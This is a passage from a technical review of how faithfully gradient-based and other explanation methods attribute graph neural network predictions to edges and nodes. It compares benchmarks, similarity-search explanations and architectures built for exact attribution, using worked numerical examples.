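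The comparison also put AMP-ave at a disadvantage. He and Mishne ran it with gradients, which corresponds to LRP with γ = 0. Xiong and colleagues had reported low accuracy in that setting and recommended lowering γ from 3 to 0 across the layers. On their own infection data, where a GCN predicts who will be infected after four time steps, AMP-ave's top five walks included the true infection chain 94.22% of the time. Walks they built from the edges that integrated gradients ranked highest did clearly worse. Ranking edges one at a time can mix pieces of different routes.

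With one weight per edge for the whole network, the average similarity between GNNExplainer's masks and Positive Gradients was 0.85, down from 0.998 for the coloured neighbours. As on Cora, a mask that keeps every edge could score as high. It would reach 0.85 if 72% of the edges had positive gradients. GNNExplainer ran for only 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.003. The standard implementation uses the Adam optimiser, which moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. Weights that start near 0.5 would therefore end between about 0.43 and 0.57, making the mask nearly uniform.

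Per-layer gradients and per-layer occlusion, by contrast, were very similar in all four layers, despite the ReLU units. He and Mishne repeated this comparison on their 120 GCN, GAT and GIN models for real data, averaging over test examples and layers, and concluded that the linear result also holds for these models.

High cosine similarity is weaker evidence than a match on individual edges would be, because it depends mostly on the largest scores. If three arcs have gradients of 10, 1 and 1 and occlusion scores of 10, −1 and −1, the similarity is 0.96, although the gradient has the wrong sign for two of the three. High similarity is good evidence that the gradient finds the few arcs with large effects in each layer, but little evidence that it orders the rest correctly, which matters when N is large.

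### Linear agreement

Wang and colleagues approach the same problem through linear agreement, the property that an explanation method's scores for a linear function are the function's own weights. Plain gradients and the averaged gradients used in integrated gradients both have this property. It is only useful if the model is close to linear in the inputs being scored. Wang and colleagues prove that a GCN with ReLU units is locally linear in its node features, but that with more than one graph layer it isn't locally linear in the adjacency matrix, because the matrix is used in every layer. Giving each edge a separate weight in each layer removes this source of nonlinearity.

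They also measured how much it matters by changing the edge weights at random, using each explanation to predict the change in output, and averaging the squared error (lower is better). One test shifted each weight by up to 0.5 in either direction, and the other deleted each edge with probability 0.5.

| Method | BA-Shapes, shifted | BA-Shapes, deleted | Cora, shifted | Cora, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
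| Edge gradient | 0.19 | 1.57 | 0.0007 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty graph | 1.59 | 6.49 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| GNNExplainer, fractional weights | 0.28 | 1.35 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GNNExplainer, low weights dropped | 0.26 | 1.29 | 3.81 | 0.53 |
| KEC | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.0004 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues' own method, KEC, fits a simple model that uses powers of the adjacency matrix, which allows for nonlinear effects. On Cora, the edge gradient predicts the effect of shifted edge weights almost perfectly, but its error is about 500 times larger when edges are deleted. The edge gradient also beats integrated gradients in every column of the results table. Wang and colleagues suggest that an empty graph is too far from any real input to be a sensible baseline for integrated gradients, whereas a black image works well enough for pictures. Their test deletes about half of all edges at once,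 which is much harsher than removing the top few, so a method could do badly here and still choose a good explanatory subgraph.

### Networks built for exact attribution

Two papers from 2026 change the network so that its output can be decomposed exactly. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) replace the ordinary layers inside a GIN with B-cos units. Each unit takes the cosine of the angle between its input and its weights, raises it to a power B while keeping its sign, and multiplies the result by the length of the input. It therefore responds strongly only to inputs that point in the same direction as its weights. For any input, the whole network can be written as a single matrix times the node features, so the prediction splits exactly into one contribution per feature of each node. One forward and one backward pass compute these contributions.

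With B = 2, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and misses) fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1, a set of compounds screened against lung cancer, and from 0.79 to 0.73 on a set of molecules tested against HIV. It was unchanged on a node-classification benchmark and rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on handwritten digits turned into graphs. On three datasets with known explanations, the overlap between the top-ranked nodes and the correct ones was 0.84, 0.96 and 0.91, compared with 0.54, 0.83 and 0.63 for integrated gradients on an ordinary GIN. GNNExplainer did worse than integrated gradients on two of the three.

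Groß and colleagues acknowledge that these overlaps measure plausibility, and they base their claim of faithfulness on the decomposition being exact. But an exact decomposition can still be wrong about the effect of deleting a feature. Suppose a B-cos unit has B = 2, weights (1, 0) and an input of (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6 and the input's length is 5, so the output is 5 · 0.36 = 1.8, and the decomposition assigns all of it to the first feature. Setting the second feature to 0 should therefore change nothing, but it raises the output to 3 because the input now points in the same direction as the weights. The experiments include no deletion or retention test to show how often this matters. The method scores nodes and their features, and Groß and colleagues leave edge scores to future work.

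The other design removes the numerical error from integrated gradients. These are a case of Aumann–Shapley attribution, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among continuous quantities. In *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace ReLU in a GIN with z + θz², where θ is learned, and normalisation with a simple scaling. The output is then a polynomial in the node features, and each layer at most doubles its degree. With four layers, the gradient along the path has a degree of at most 15, so a standard rule for numerical integration (Gauss–Legendre) can compute its integral exactly from 8 points. In the four-node graph, one point is enough, because the edge gradients grow in proportion to the weights along the path and their values halfway are their exact averages.

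On all five datasets, accuracy either fell by less than one percentage point or rose. It fell from 81.78% to 80.98% on Mutagenicity and rose from 83.62% to 84.34% on BACE, another set of molecules. Some of the polynomial networks needed much longer training, for example 800 passes through the data instead of 100 on Mutagenicity. The full system, APEX, did better than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, Grad-CAM, FlowX and integrated gradients on both the deletion and the retention test. These tests shuffled the features of the selected or remaining nodes and left all edges in place.

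Exact integration doesn't seem to be what made the explanations more faithful. On the same polynomial networks, ordinary integrated gradients with 50 points scored nearly the same as APEX on both tests. Exact integration is faster, with 8 evaluations instead of 50, and its scores add up to the right total without a convergence check.

APEX scores node features, but the argument extends to edges because the output of these networks is also a polynomial in the edge weights. Each layer multiplies by a weight and then squares, so the degree in the edge weights is at most 2, 6, 14 and 30 after one, two, three and four layers. Fifteen gradient evaluations would therefore give exact integrated gradients for every edge of a four-layer network. These scores would still depend on an empty graph as the baseline, which did badly in Wang and colleagues' test.

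## Explaining why two nodes are judged similar

The experiments described so far mostly explain class labels. People also use GNNs for similarity search, where a user picks a node, such as a paper, and the system ranks the other nodes by their similarity to it. Daza and colleagues compared plain edge gradients, integrated gradients and GNNExplainer as ways to identify which edges account for the similarity score of a pair of nodes. They concluded that the two gradient methods suit this task better.

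Their main model is a two-layer GCN. The final numbers at a node form its embedding z, and the similarity of nodes p and q is the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

y = (z_p · z_q) / (|z_p| |z_q|)

It runs from −1 to 1. The data has no labels for which nodes are similar, so they trained the GCN in four ways that don't need labels. A graph autoencoder (GAE) learns embeddings from which one can reconstruct the edges, and a variational graph autoencoder (VGAE) is its probabilistic version. Deep Graph Infomax (DGI) maximises the mutual information between each node's embedding and a summary of the whole graph. GRACE compares versions of a node with altered neighbourhoods and features.

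The experiments used seven graphs. In the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, linked papers are usually alike. In Chameleon and Squirrel (Wikipedia pages joined by hyperlinks) and Actor (actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page), linked nodes often differ. DBpedia50k is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things.

### The gradient of a similarity

Suppose node p adds up messages of (3, 0) from neighbour a and (1, 2) from neighbour b, so that z_p = (4, 2), and that z_q is fixed at (1, 0). The similarity is 4/√20 ≈ 0.89. For an edge that brings the message m to p, the gradient is

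∂y/∂ω = (u_q − y · u_p) · m / |z_p|

where u_p and u_q are the embeddings scaled to length 1. This gives 0.13 for the edge from a and −0.13 for the edge from b. The message from b does point partly towards q, since its own cosine with z_q is 0.45. Its edge still gets a negative score because the message pulls the total away from q.

In this simple model, the gradients of p's edges always add up to zero, because multiplying all the messages by the same number changes the length of z_p but not its direction. So unless every gradient is zero, some edges have positive scores and others negative. The sum need not be zero in a GCN, where a node's self-loop also contributes.

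The sizes of the gradients are much less reliable than their signs here. Deleting the edge from a lowers the similarity by 0.45, while deleting the edge from b raises it by 0.11, yet the two gradients have the same magnitude. This happens even with a single linear layer, because the cosine is nonlinear.

Daza and colleagues argue that the sign matters more for similarity than for classification. A few edges may be enough to determine a paper's field, so an explanation can reasonably discard the rest. But a similarity score can change slightly with every edge in either neighbourhood, and a mask with values between 0 and 1 can't distinguish the edges that raise the score from those that lower it.

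### Three criteria

The experiment splits the edges at a threshold, which is 0 for both gradient methods and 0.5 for GNNExplainer's mask. It then computes the similarity again twice, once with only the edges above the threshold and once with only those below it, and records the two changes:

change_above = y(edges above only) − y(G)

change_below = y(edges below only) − y(G)

Daza and colleagues want explanations to have three properties:

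- **Actionable:** keeping the edges on one side of the threshold has a predictable effect on the similarity.
- **Consistent:** keeping the edges above the threshold has a different effect from keeping those below it.
- **Sparse:** a small part of the explanation has the same effects as all of it.

If S is the set of edges above the threshold, the first change is the retention score with its sign reversed, and the second is the deletion score with its sign reversed. The ideal is different, though, because a larger rise in similarity counts in the explanation's favour here. That suits a signed gradient, but it is an odd standard for GNNExplainer, which looks for a subgraph that preserves the prediction. A perfect mask would leave the similarity unchanged, so it would get no credit for raising it.

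For consistency, they sampled 1,000 random pairs of nodes and counted how often each change was positive or negative. If a₁ and a₂ are the two counts for the edges above the threshold, and b₁ and b₂ the counts for those below, then

effect overlap = (min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂)) / (max(a₁, b₁) + max(a₂, b₂))

An overlap of 0 means that one intervention always raises the similarity and the other always lowers it. If both interventions always change the similarity, the formula simplifies to (1 − d)/(1 + d), where d is the difference between the shares of pairs whose similarity each intervention raises. For example, if keeping the upper edges raises the similarity of 95% of the pairs and keeping the lower edges raises it for 5%, d is 0.9 and the overlap is about 0.05. If both interventions raise the similarity half the time, the overlap is 1.

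The overlap doesn't reflect how large the changes are or which of the two interventions causes the increase, so it has to be read alongside the average changes.

### Results

On Cora with GAE embeddings, the overlap was 0.451 for GNNExplainer, 0.033 for plain gradients and 0.013 for integrated gradients. By the simplified formula, the two interventions differed by 38 percentage points for GNNExplainer in how often they raised the similarity, by 94 for plain gradients and by 97 for integrated gradients. Here are those results next to two harder cases:

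| Graph and training | Method | Average change, edges above only | Average change, edges below only | Effect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GAE | GNNExplainer | 0.133 | 0.019 | 0.451 |
| | Edge gradient | 0.118 | −0.076 | 0.033 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.279 | −0.067 | 0.013 |
| Squirrel, GAE | GNNExplainer | 0.386 | 0.357 | 0.411 |
| | Edge gradient | 0.520 | −0.126 | 0.160 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.755 | −0.317 | 0.038 |
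| Actor, DGI | GNNExplainer | −0.009 | −0.000 | 0.552 |
| | Edge gradient | −0.009 | −0.012 | 0.511 |
| | Integrated gradients | −0.087 | −0.373 | 0.491 |

With the two-layer GCN, both gradient methods had lower overlap than GNNExplainer in all 28 combinations of graph and training method. Integrated gradients had lower overlap than plain gradients in 22 of the 28, and the other six all used GRACE.

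GNNExplainer's masks contain some information about direction, though far less than the gradients do. Its overlaps are about 0.4 to 0.5. An overlap of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of 33 percentage points between the two interventions, while two coin tosses would give an overlap near 1. Daza and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they take these overlaps to mean that GNNExplainer's edges raise the score in almost half of the cases and lower it in the rest.

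On Squirrel, keeping either half of GNNExplainer's split raised the average similarity by more than 0.35. The same pattern appears on Chameleon, Actor and Pubmed with GAE embeddings, though less strongly on the last two. Perhaps cutting almost any large set of edges makes nodes in these graphs look more alike, in which case part of the 0.520 for plain gradients doesn't come from choosing the right edges. A baseline that keeps random edges would have measured this effect, but the study doesn't have one. The drops in similarity are better evidence for the gradients, because if cutting edges tends to raise the similarity, a set of edges that lowers it when kept must have been chosen well.

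Daza and colleagues also give an example from DBpedia50k, where *Lilium* and *Dendrobium*, two genera of flowering plants, have a similarity of 0.705. Integrated gradients gave the largest positive scores to the links from both genera to "Plant" and "Flowering Plant". GNNExplainer highlighted a few edges, none of them attached to either genus. A reader will find the first explanation much more plausible, but it is not necessarily more faithful, because the model could in principle have relied on the more distant edges.

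### Where keeping the positive edges fails

Daza and colleagues write that keeping the edges below the threshold always lowers the similarity score, and that keeping the edges above it raises the score just as reliably. Their results include an exception to the second claim. On Actor with DGI embeddings, keeping the edges with positive gradients lowered the average similarity by 0.009, and using integrated gradients instead lowered it by 0.087.

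Averages also hide individual failures. For plain gradients on Chameleon with DGI embeddings, the two interventions changed the similarity by 0.515 and −0.196 on average. But the overlap was 0.326, so the interventions differed by only 51 percentage points in how often they raised the similarity.

The study by Daza and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, has an appendix covering four more architectures, where exceptions are common. Across all architectures, the study tested 116 combinations of architecture, graph and training method. Keeping the edges with positive gradients raised the average similarity in all 87 combinations that used GAE, VGAE or GRACE. With DGI, it lowered the average in 17 of 29, including all six of the smaller graphs for GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's earlier embedding separate from what its neighbours send.

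In four combinations, keeping only the edges with negative gradients also had the opposite of the expected effect, raising the average similarity by 0.013 to 0.047. With integrated gradients, the similarity fell as expected in all four, which is some evidence that averaging along the path corrects signs that are wrong at the original graph.

With DGI and GraphSAGE, GNNExplainer had a lower overlap than both gradient methods on five of the six graphs. Daza and colleagues attribute this to GNNExplainer's interventions having almost no effect. That fits four of the graphs but not Citeseer, where keeping the edges below its threshold lowered the similarity by 0.365. Their second suggestion, that almost any change to the graph reduces these similarities, fits better. Integrated gradients still carried some information with DGI and GraphSAGE, since keeping the negative edges lowered the similarity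 more than keeping the positive ones on all six graphs.

The fragility might arise because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. If DGI gives most nodes nearly the same embedding, their similarities start close to 1, and cutting edges can do little except lower them. The published tables list only the changes in similarity, not the starting values, so they aren't enough to confirm this.

The same ceiling matters for similarity search in general, because users usually want explanations for the top few results, whose similarity is already high. Random pairs of nodes are often far apart in the graph, and their similarity has more room to rise. The test may therefore be easier on the sampled pairs than on the pairs people would ask about.

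### What weight the kept edges have

The printed equations raise a more basic problem. To keep the edges above the threshold, one would expect to give each of them a weight of 1 and the others 0. The equations instead keep each selected edge's explanation score and multiply the adjacency matrix by it:

M_above(i, j) = M(i, j) if M(i, j) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

new embeddings = GNN(X, A ⊙ M_above)

Here M(i, j) is the edge's score, t is the threshold and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. An edge with a gradient of 0.13 would then stay in the graph with a weight of 0.13, and one with a gradient of −0.13 would have a negative weight. Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions replacing the scores with 1, so it is unclear which version the experiments used.

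The difference can be large. In the example with messages (3, 0) and (1, 2), keeping only the negative edge with a weight of 1 gives z_p = (1, 2) and a similarity of 0.45. With a weight of −0.13, the message reverses direction, so z_p becomes about (−0.13, −0.27) and the similarity is −0.45. The similarity falls by 0.45 in the first case and by 1.34 in the second. No real graph has an edge that reverses its message, so the second result is little evidence of what the model would do without the positive edges. Negative weights can also break the GCN's normalisation, which divides by the square root of a node's total edge weight.

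Weighting edges by their gradients also makes the test easier to pass. Setting the weights in proportion to the positive gradients is equivalent to starting from an empty graph and taking a step along those gradients. This step tends to raise the output as long as the gradient is similar in the empty and full graphs. That similarity is a weaker requirement than correctly dividing the real graph's edges into those that help and those that hurt.

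The finding about sparsity depends most on whether the kept edges all had a weight of 1 or were weighted by their scores. Daza and colleagues dropped the weakest scores on each side of the threshold in steps of 10%, up to 90%, and found that the average changes and the overlap stayed almost constant. If every kept edge had a weight of 1, this would be strong evidence that a tenth of the edges can replace the whole explanation. If the edges were weighted by their scores, the weakest ones already had almost no influence, so removing them would change little anyway. Suppose one edge has a score of 0.5 and nine have scores of 0.01 each. Dropping the nine removes 90% of the total weight if every edge has a weight of 1, but only 15% if the scores are the weights.

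The pruning test also covers less than the main experiment, because Daza and colleagues ran it only with integrated gradients and only on GAE embeddings, where integrated gradients already did very well. They chose integrated gradients because its explanations had proved actionable and consistent, so the test doesn't show whether explanations from plain gradients would still work with 90% of their edges removed. The signs of plain gradients did nearly as well on Cora, but pruning relies on their sizes, which were unreliable in the two-message example.

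## Benchmarks against random edges and other explainers

Daza and colleagues did not include a random-edge baseline, and the benchmarks that do seem to contradict each other. In one, random edges beat gradients on most datasets. In another, edge gradients easily beat random deletion, while GNNExplainer hardly does better than chance. Much of the conflict arises because some teams take gradients with respect to the edges and others with respect to the node features.

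### Node gradients and edge gradients

In the four-node graph, the 12 that node a ends with is twice its own starting value of 1 plus d's value of 10. The starting values of b and c don't count, because neither is back at a after exactly two steps. The gradients with respect to the starting values are therefore 2 for a, 0 for b, 0 for c and 1 for d. Averaging the two endpoints of each edge, as Luo and colleagues did in one of their baselines, gives these scores:

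| Edge | Average of node gradients | Edge gradient | Fall after deleting the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–c | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| c–d | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| a–b | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The node gradients rank edge c–d last, although it carries 10 of the output's 12. They measure how the output responds to a change in a node's value, not how much of the output travels over an edge. Node c has a gradient of 0, but removing it would reduce the output to 1.

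Self-loops reduce this problem because they let a direct neighbour's own value stay at the target node until the last layer. Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, found that many explanation methods miss important neighbours when a GNN has no self-loops. Their saliency score for a neighbour is the average absolute derivative with respect to its features, so it would be 0 for b and c here.

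### Random edges against feature gradients

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, reported that random edges had the best faithfulness scores on most of their nine real datasets. These include citation networks, the molecules in MUTAG, and networks of loan applicants, criminal defendants and credit card holders. The team measured the unfaithfulness of an explanation in three steps:

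1. Make slightly altered copies of the node by adding noise to its features and rewiring a few of its edges.
2. In the original and in each copy, keep only the top 25% of the node's features or edges, as ranked by the explanation method, and set the rest to zero.
3. Run the model with and without this mask, and average the distance between the two sets of class probabilities.

This is a retention test averaged over similar inputs, and lower scores are better. Agarwal and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the score:

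unfaithfulness ≤ γ · (1 + |K|)/|K| · ‖Δ‖

K is the set containing the node and its copies, γ caps how fast the model's output can change, and Δ is the difference the mask makes. The team ranked its nine methods (two of them random) by this limit and by measured unfaithfulness, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72.

The limit is less useful for choosing between two explanations of the same kind. If an explanation consists of features, Δ is the list of discarded feature values. For example, if a node has features of 5 and 1 and the model uses only the 1, keeping the 5 gives a Δ of size 1, and keeping the 1 gives a Δ of size 5. The limit is therefore lower for the explanation that keeps the feature the model ignores.

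The measured scores for two of the datasets were:

| Method | What it keeps | Credit card holders | Ogbn-arxiv (citations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | Features | 0.098 | 0.529 |
| Gradient | Features | 0.092 | 0.528 |
| Integrated gradients | Features | 0.147 | 0.528 |
| Random edges | Edges | 0.020 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | Edges and features | 0.021 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | Edges | 0.028 | 0.338 |

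The gradient methods here differentiate with respect to the target node's own features and leave its edges in place, whereas the random-edges baseline leaves the features in place. The baseline's lead over the gradients therefore shows mainly that these models tolerate losing edges better than losing features. Random features are the fair baseline for the gradients. Plain gradients do slightly better than random features on the credit card data and no better on Ogbn-arxiv, while integrated gradients do worse on the credit card data.

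Random edges may also do well because a quarter of a large neighbourhood is a good sample of it. Each credit card holder is connected to an average of 96 others who have similar spending and payment patterns. If the model averages over neighbours, 24 random ones will give nearly the same result as all 96. A retention test on such a graph has little power to separate good edge rankings from bad ones.

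### Node gradients on synthetic graphs and molecules

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduced GraphXAI, a library for testing explanation methods. It includes ShapeGGen, which generates synthetic graphs meant to avoid the problems that Faber and colleagues had listed, such as redundant evidence. ShapeGGen grows about 1,200 subgraphs, each around a motif such as a house, and joins them so that every node has one or two motifs in its immediate neighbourhood. The model has to predict whether each node has one or two.

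ShapeGGen also marks the nodes, edges and features that count as the correct explanation. It marks every motif node within three steps of the target, but the label depends only on motifs that touch the target's immediate neighbourhood. Some node features correlate with the label, so a model could do fairly well without finding the motifs. Agreement with the marked explanation therefore still measures plausibility.

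The library's faithfulness score is again a retention test. It keeps the top 25% of nodes and computes 1 − e^(−KL), where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the class probabilities have moved. A score of 0 means no change. These are the results for explanations made of nodes, with a GIN on the ShapeGGen graph:

| Dataset | Random | Gradient | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | SubgraphX |
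|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeGGen | 0.579 | 0.392 | 0.545 | 0.534 | 0.254 |
| MUTAG | 0.590 | 0.598 | 0.443 | 0.618 | 0.611 |
| Benzene | 0.513 | 0.262 | 0.182 | 0.444 | 0.513 |
| Fluoride carbonyl | 0.440 | 0.210 | 0.174 | 0.423 | 0.466 |

SubgraphX is the most faithful explainer on the synthetic ShapeGGen graph but no better than random on the molecules, where integrated gradients do best. The results also depend on the model. With a GCN on the same synthetic graph, integrated gradients score 0.672, worse than the 0.638 for random nodes.

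On the benzene dataset, where the model predicts whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, integrated gradients have the best retention score, a measure of faithfulness, but the lowest plausibility. Their explanations' overlap with the ring atoms is 0.044, compared with 0.108 for random nodes and 0.371 for SubgraphX, the highest score.

GraphXAI has no gradient results for edges, because its gradient methods score only nodes and features. Among the methods that do score edges, the two criteria again rank the methods differently. On the ShapeGGen graph, PGExplainer has the lowest unfaithfulness (0.171, against 0.419 for random edges) but overlaps less with the marked edges than random edges do. SubgraphX overlaps the most but has an unfaithfulness of 0.548.

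### When the scoring rule decides the result

In *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), gradients look useless on one faithfulness score and excellent on another. For the citation networks, the benchmark keeps each feature to the extent that the explanation's mask allows and fills in the rest with noise Z drawn from the data:

new input = M · X + (1 − M) · Z

The score is the share of trials in which the predicted class stays the same. With a GCN on Cora, GNNExplainer scored 0.71 and the plain gradient scored 0.15, the same as an explanation that keeps nothing. Input-times-gradient, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, matched the empty explanation's score to two decimals in all 12 combinations of dataset and model.

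That match is suspicious because the formula uses the size of the scores, not only their order. If the gradients are small numbers like 0.01 and go into the formula unscaled, the new input is 99% noise for every feature, and even a perfect ranking would score like an empty explanation. Rescaling the gradients or leaving the top features unchanged would show whether this is the cause.

The second score comes from film reviews turned into graphs of words. Rathee and colleagues kept or deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the nodes and averaged the results, so the scores depend only on how each method ranked the nodes. With a GCN, the gradient scored 0.02 for retention and 0.39 for deletion. GNNExplainer scored 0.56 and −0.01, which means that deleting the words it chose made the model slightly more confident. With a GIN, the two methods scored almost the same (0.25 and 0.31 for the gradient,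 0.24 and 0.32 for GNNExplainer).

This comparison puts GNNExplainer at a disadvantage, because the team converted its edge scores into node scores by splitting each one between the edge's endpoints. GNNExplainer did better in another of their tests. They took nodes in Cora that a model had misclassified, added ten edges from each one to training nodes with its correct label, and retrained the model. Most of the predictions became correct, which is good evidence that the models used the new edges. With a GCN, GNNExplainer's top 20 nodes included 84% of the new neighbours, compared with 46% for the gradient and 32% for integrated gradients. A method that scores edges has an advantage over one that scores node features when the task is to find added edges.

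### Gradients computed on the edges

Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, took gradients with respect to messages instead of nodes. Their saliency score for an edge is the sum of the derivatives of the output with respect to every number in the messages that cross it, in both directions.

This is similar to the edge gradient, but an edge weight multiplies the whole message, so the derivative with respect to the weight is the sum of the same derivatives, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the message. For a message of (−2, 1) whose numbers both have a derivative of 1, the saliency score is 2 and the edge gradient is −1. The printed formula also writes the message as a single vector that a node sends along all of its edges. If the code differentiates with respect to that shared vector, the score again becomes a sum of two node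 scores.

The team compared it with random scores, GNNExplainer, occlusion and a version of LIME. Their LIME multiplies the messages on randomly chosen edges by random weights between 0 and 1, repeats this many times, fits a linear model that predicts the output from the weights, and uses the coefficients as edge scores. On two datasets they measured the share of correct edges among the top-ranked ones. On the other three they deleted the top five edges one by one and added up the drops in the output. Higher is better on both measures.

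| Method | BA-Shapes, correct edges | Benzene rings, correct edges | Cora, deletion | Coauthor, deletion | Amazon, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Saliency | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1.78 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.14 | 1.59 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2.13 | 1.55 | 0.37 |

Saliency beat random edges and GNNExplainer on all five datasets. On the four real ones, it trailed occlusion and LIME, reaching 71% to 83% of occlusion's deletion score. The deletion test favors occlusion, which ranks edges by nearly the quantity the test measures. Occlusion is also slow. On Amazon, a network of products that people often buy together, it averaged 705 seconds per explanation, compared with 79 for LIME.

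### What the sign is worth

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent test of edge scores in *Measuring What Matters*. They used two-layer GCNs and GATs on ten tasks, each predicting a class or a number for a node or for a link between two nodes. To measure faithfulness, they deleted edges one at a time, in the explanation's order and, separately, in random order. Their score, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the output is strictly lower under the explanation's order than under the random one, averaged over many random orders. Deletion stops when the prediction changes or after 100 edges. Random rankings should score about 0.5.

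| Task | Saliency | Input-times-gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node, class | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Link, class | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Node, number | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Link, number | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

Every gradient method beats random, but saliency does so by a much smaller margin than the others, probably because it takes the absolute value of the gradient, as in the original method for images. Nerini and colleagues don't say whether it does, but their results are strong evidence that it does. When every edge weight is 1, multiplying the gradient by the weight changes nothing, so input-times-gradient is the signed edge gradient. If saliency also kept the sign, the two methods would rank the edges identically and need the same number of deletions to change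 a prediction, but on node classification they needed 42.1 and 38.4 on average.

The models that predict numbers provide a second clue because they use LeakyReLU, which lets a fraction of negative values through. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution change how gradients pass back through ReLU units. On both tasks, these two methods and input-times-gradient have identical edge results, including the number of deletions. All three most likely reduced to the signed edge gradient. The gaps between 1.00 and 0.57, and between 0.97 and 0.59, would then come from the sign alone.

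The earlier example with messages of 3, 1 and −2 over edges a, b and c shows how the sign affects pertinence. The signed gradient deletes a, then b, while the absolute gradient deletes a, then c. Counting only the first two deletions:

| Order | Output after one deletion | Output after two | Pertinence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | −1 | −2 | 0.67 |
| Absolute | −1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Random (average) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

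A random edge order scores 0.33 instead of 0.5 because ties count as failures. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties can push scores below 0.5 and leave a fix to later work.

They recommend input-times-gradient as the default for most graph tasks, which for edges is the plain signed edge gradient. Integrated gradients improve on it by at most 0.01, and on link classification they take 0.73 seconds per explanation instead of 0.02. The benefit might be larger in deeper networks, since two layers leave little room for the gradient to change along the path. The benchmark also has no retention test, on which the absolute gradient can do better.

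Taking absolute values may also explain why Llorente and colleagues found almost no difference between saliency maps and their variants. They did this for all the methods, which removed the sign, the difference that matters most in the 2026 results.

GNNExplainer's scores of 0.48 to 0.60 are close to chance. He and Mishne found that its masks lose most of the information about the size of the edge gradients, which may explain the low scores. Nerini and colleagues suggest instead that GNNExplainer has no access to the model's internals and has to rely on random perturbations, but this is less likely because it follows edge gradients at every step.

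### Why the rankings still differ

Nerini and colleagues say that the strength of gradient methods agrees with earlier benchmarks. They cite GraphFramEx (2022), which combines fidelity scores on real graphs, and GraphXAI among others. The GraphXAI results are about nodes, however, so the agreement pools two different methods. The benchmarks above differ in what they differentiate and in how much of the ranking they test:

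| Benchmark | Gradient with respect to | What the test keeps or deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Probing GNN Explainers | Target node's features | Keeps the top 25% of features |
| GraphXAI | Node features | Keeps the top 25% of nodes or features |
| BAGEL | Node features | Keeps features in proportion to their scores, or keeps and deletes 1% to 50% of nodes |
| Llorente and colleagues | Neighbours' features | Deletes neighbours in steps of 10% |
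| Kasanishi and colleagues | Messages | Deletes the top five edges |
| Nerini and colleagues | Edge weights | Deletes edges until the prediction changes, up to 100 |

Even with the same gradient, N can change the ranking of methods. A method that finds the five strongest edges but orders the rest badly would do well in the test by Kasanishi and colleagues, but could lose to others when dozens of edges are deleted. Fixed shares cause a different problem. Molecules in the benzene dataset have about 21 atoms on average, so the top 25% contains five atoms, while a benzene ring has six. In a typical molecule, no method can then show the whole ring, so the test partly measures how the model reacts to a broken ring.

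The rankings also depend on the type of data. LIME was the best or nearly the best method on the real datasets, but it did worse than saliency, occlusion and GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, where the nodes have no informative features. Kasanishi and colleagues suggest that fractional weights reveal little when the messages carry no meaningful information.

Random baselines also differ between papers. *Probing GNN Explainers* picks random edges at the target node, Nerini and colleagues delete edges in random order, and He and Mishne give every edge a random score between 0 and 1. Such random scores already have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 to a mask that keeps every edge.

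For a newer score, Zhang and colleagues, including the researcher who led *Probing GNN Explainers*, train a new GNN to concentrate on the nodes that an explainer selects, then test it on graphs unlike the training data. The explainer's score is the percentage improvement over ordinary training, so a rise in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66 scores 10%. They trained 11,200 models this way. Explanations score well when they pick out stable causes of the label, so a faithful explanation of the model that relied on the carbon–chlorine bond would score badly.

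## Removing the top edges and retraining the model

Apart from the score by Zhang and colleagues, the benchmarks above run the original model on inputs with parts missing or altered. The output may change because the evidence the model used is gone, or only because the input is unlike the training data. Retraining the model on cut-down graphs is meant to separate these two causes. *GInX-Eval* did this and found that gradient methods and occlusion did no better than choosing edges at random. A drawback of retraining is that the model being tested is no longer the model being explained.

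### When the graph is unfamiliar

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detects a cycle only in graphs with enough edges. In a small version of this example, every training graph has 25 edges, six of which may form a house. The model outputs 1 if the graph contains a house and has at least 20 edges, and 0 otherwise. The edge requirement never causes an error in training because every training graph meets it.

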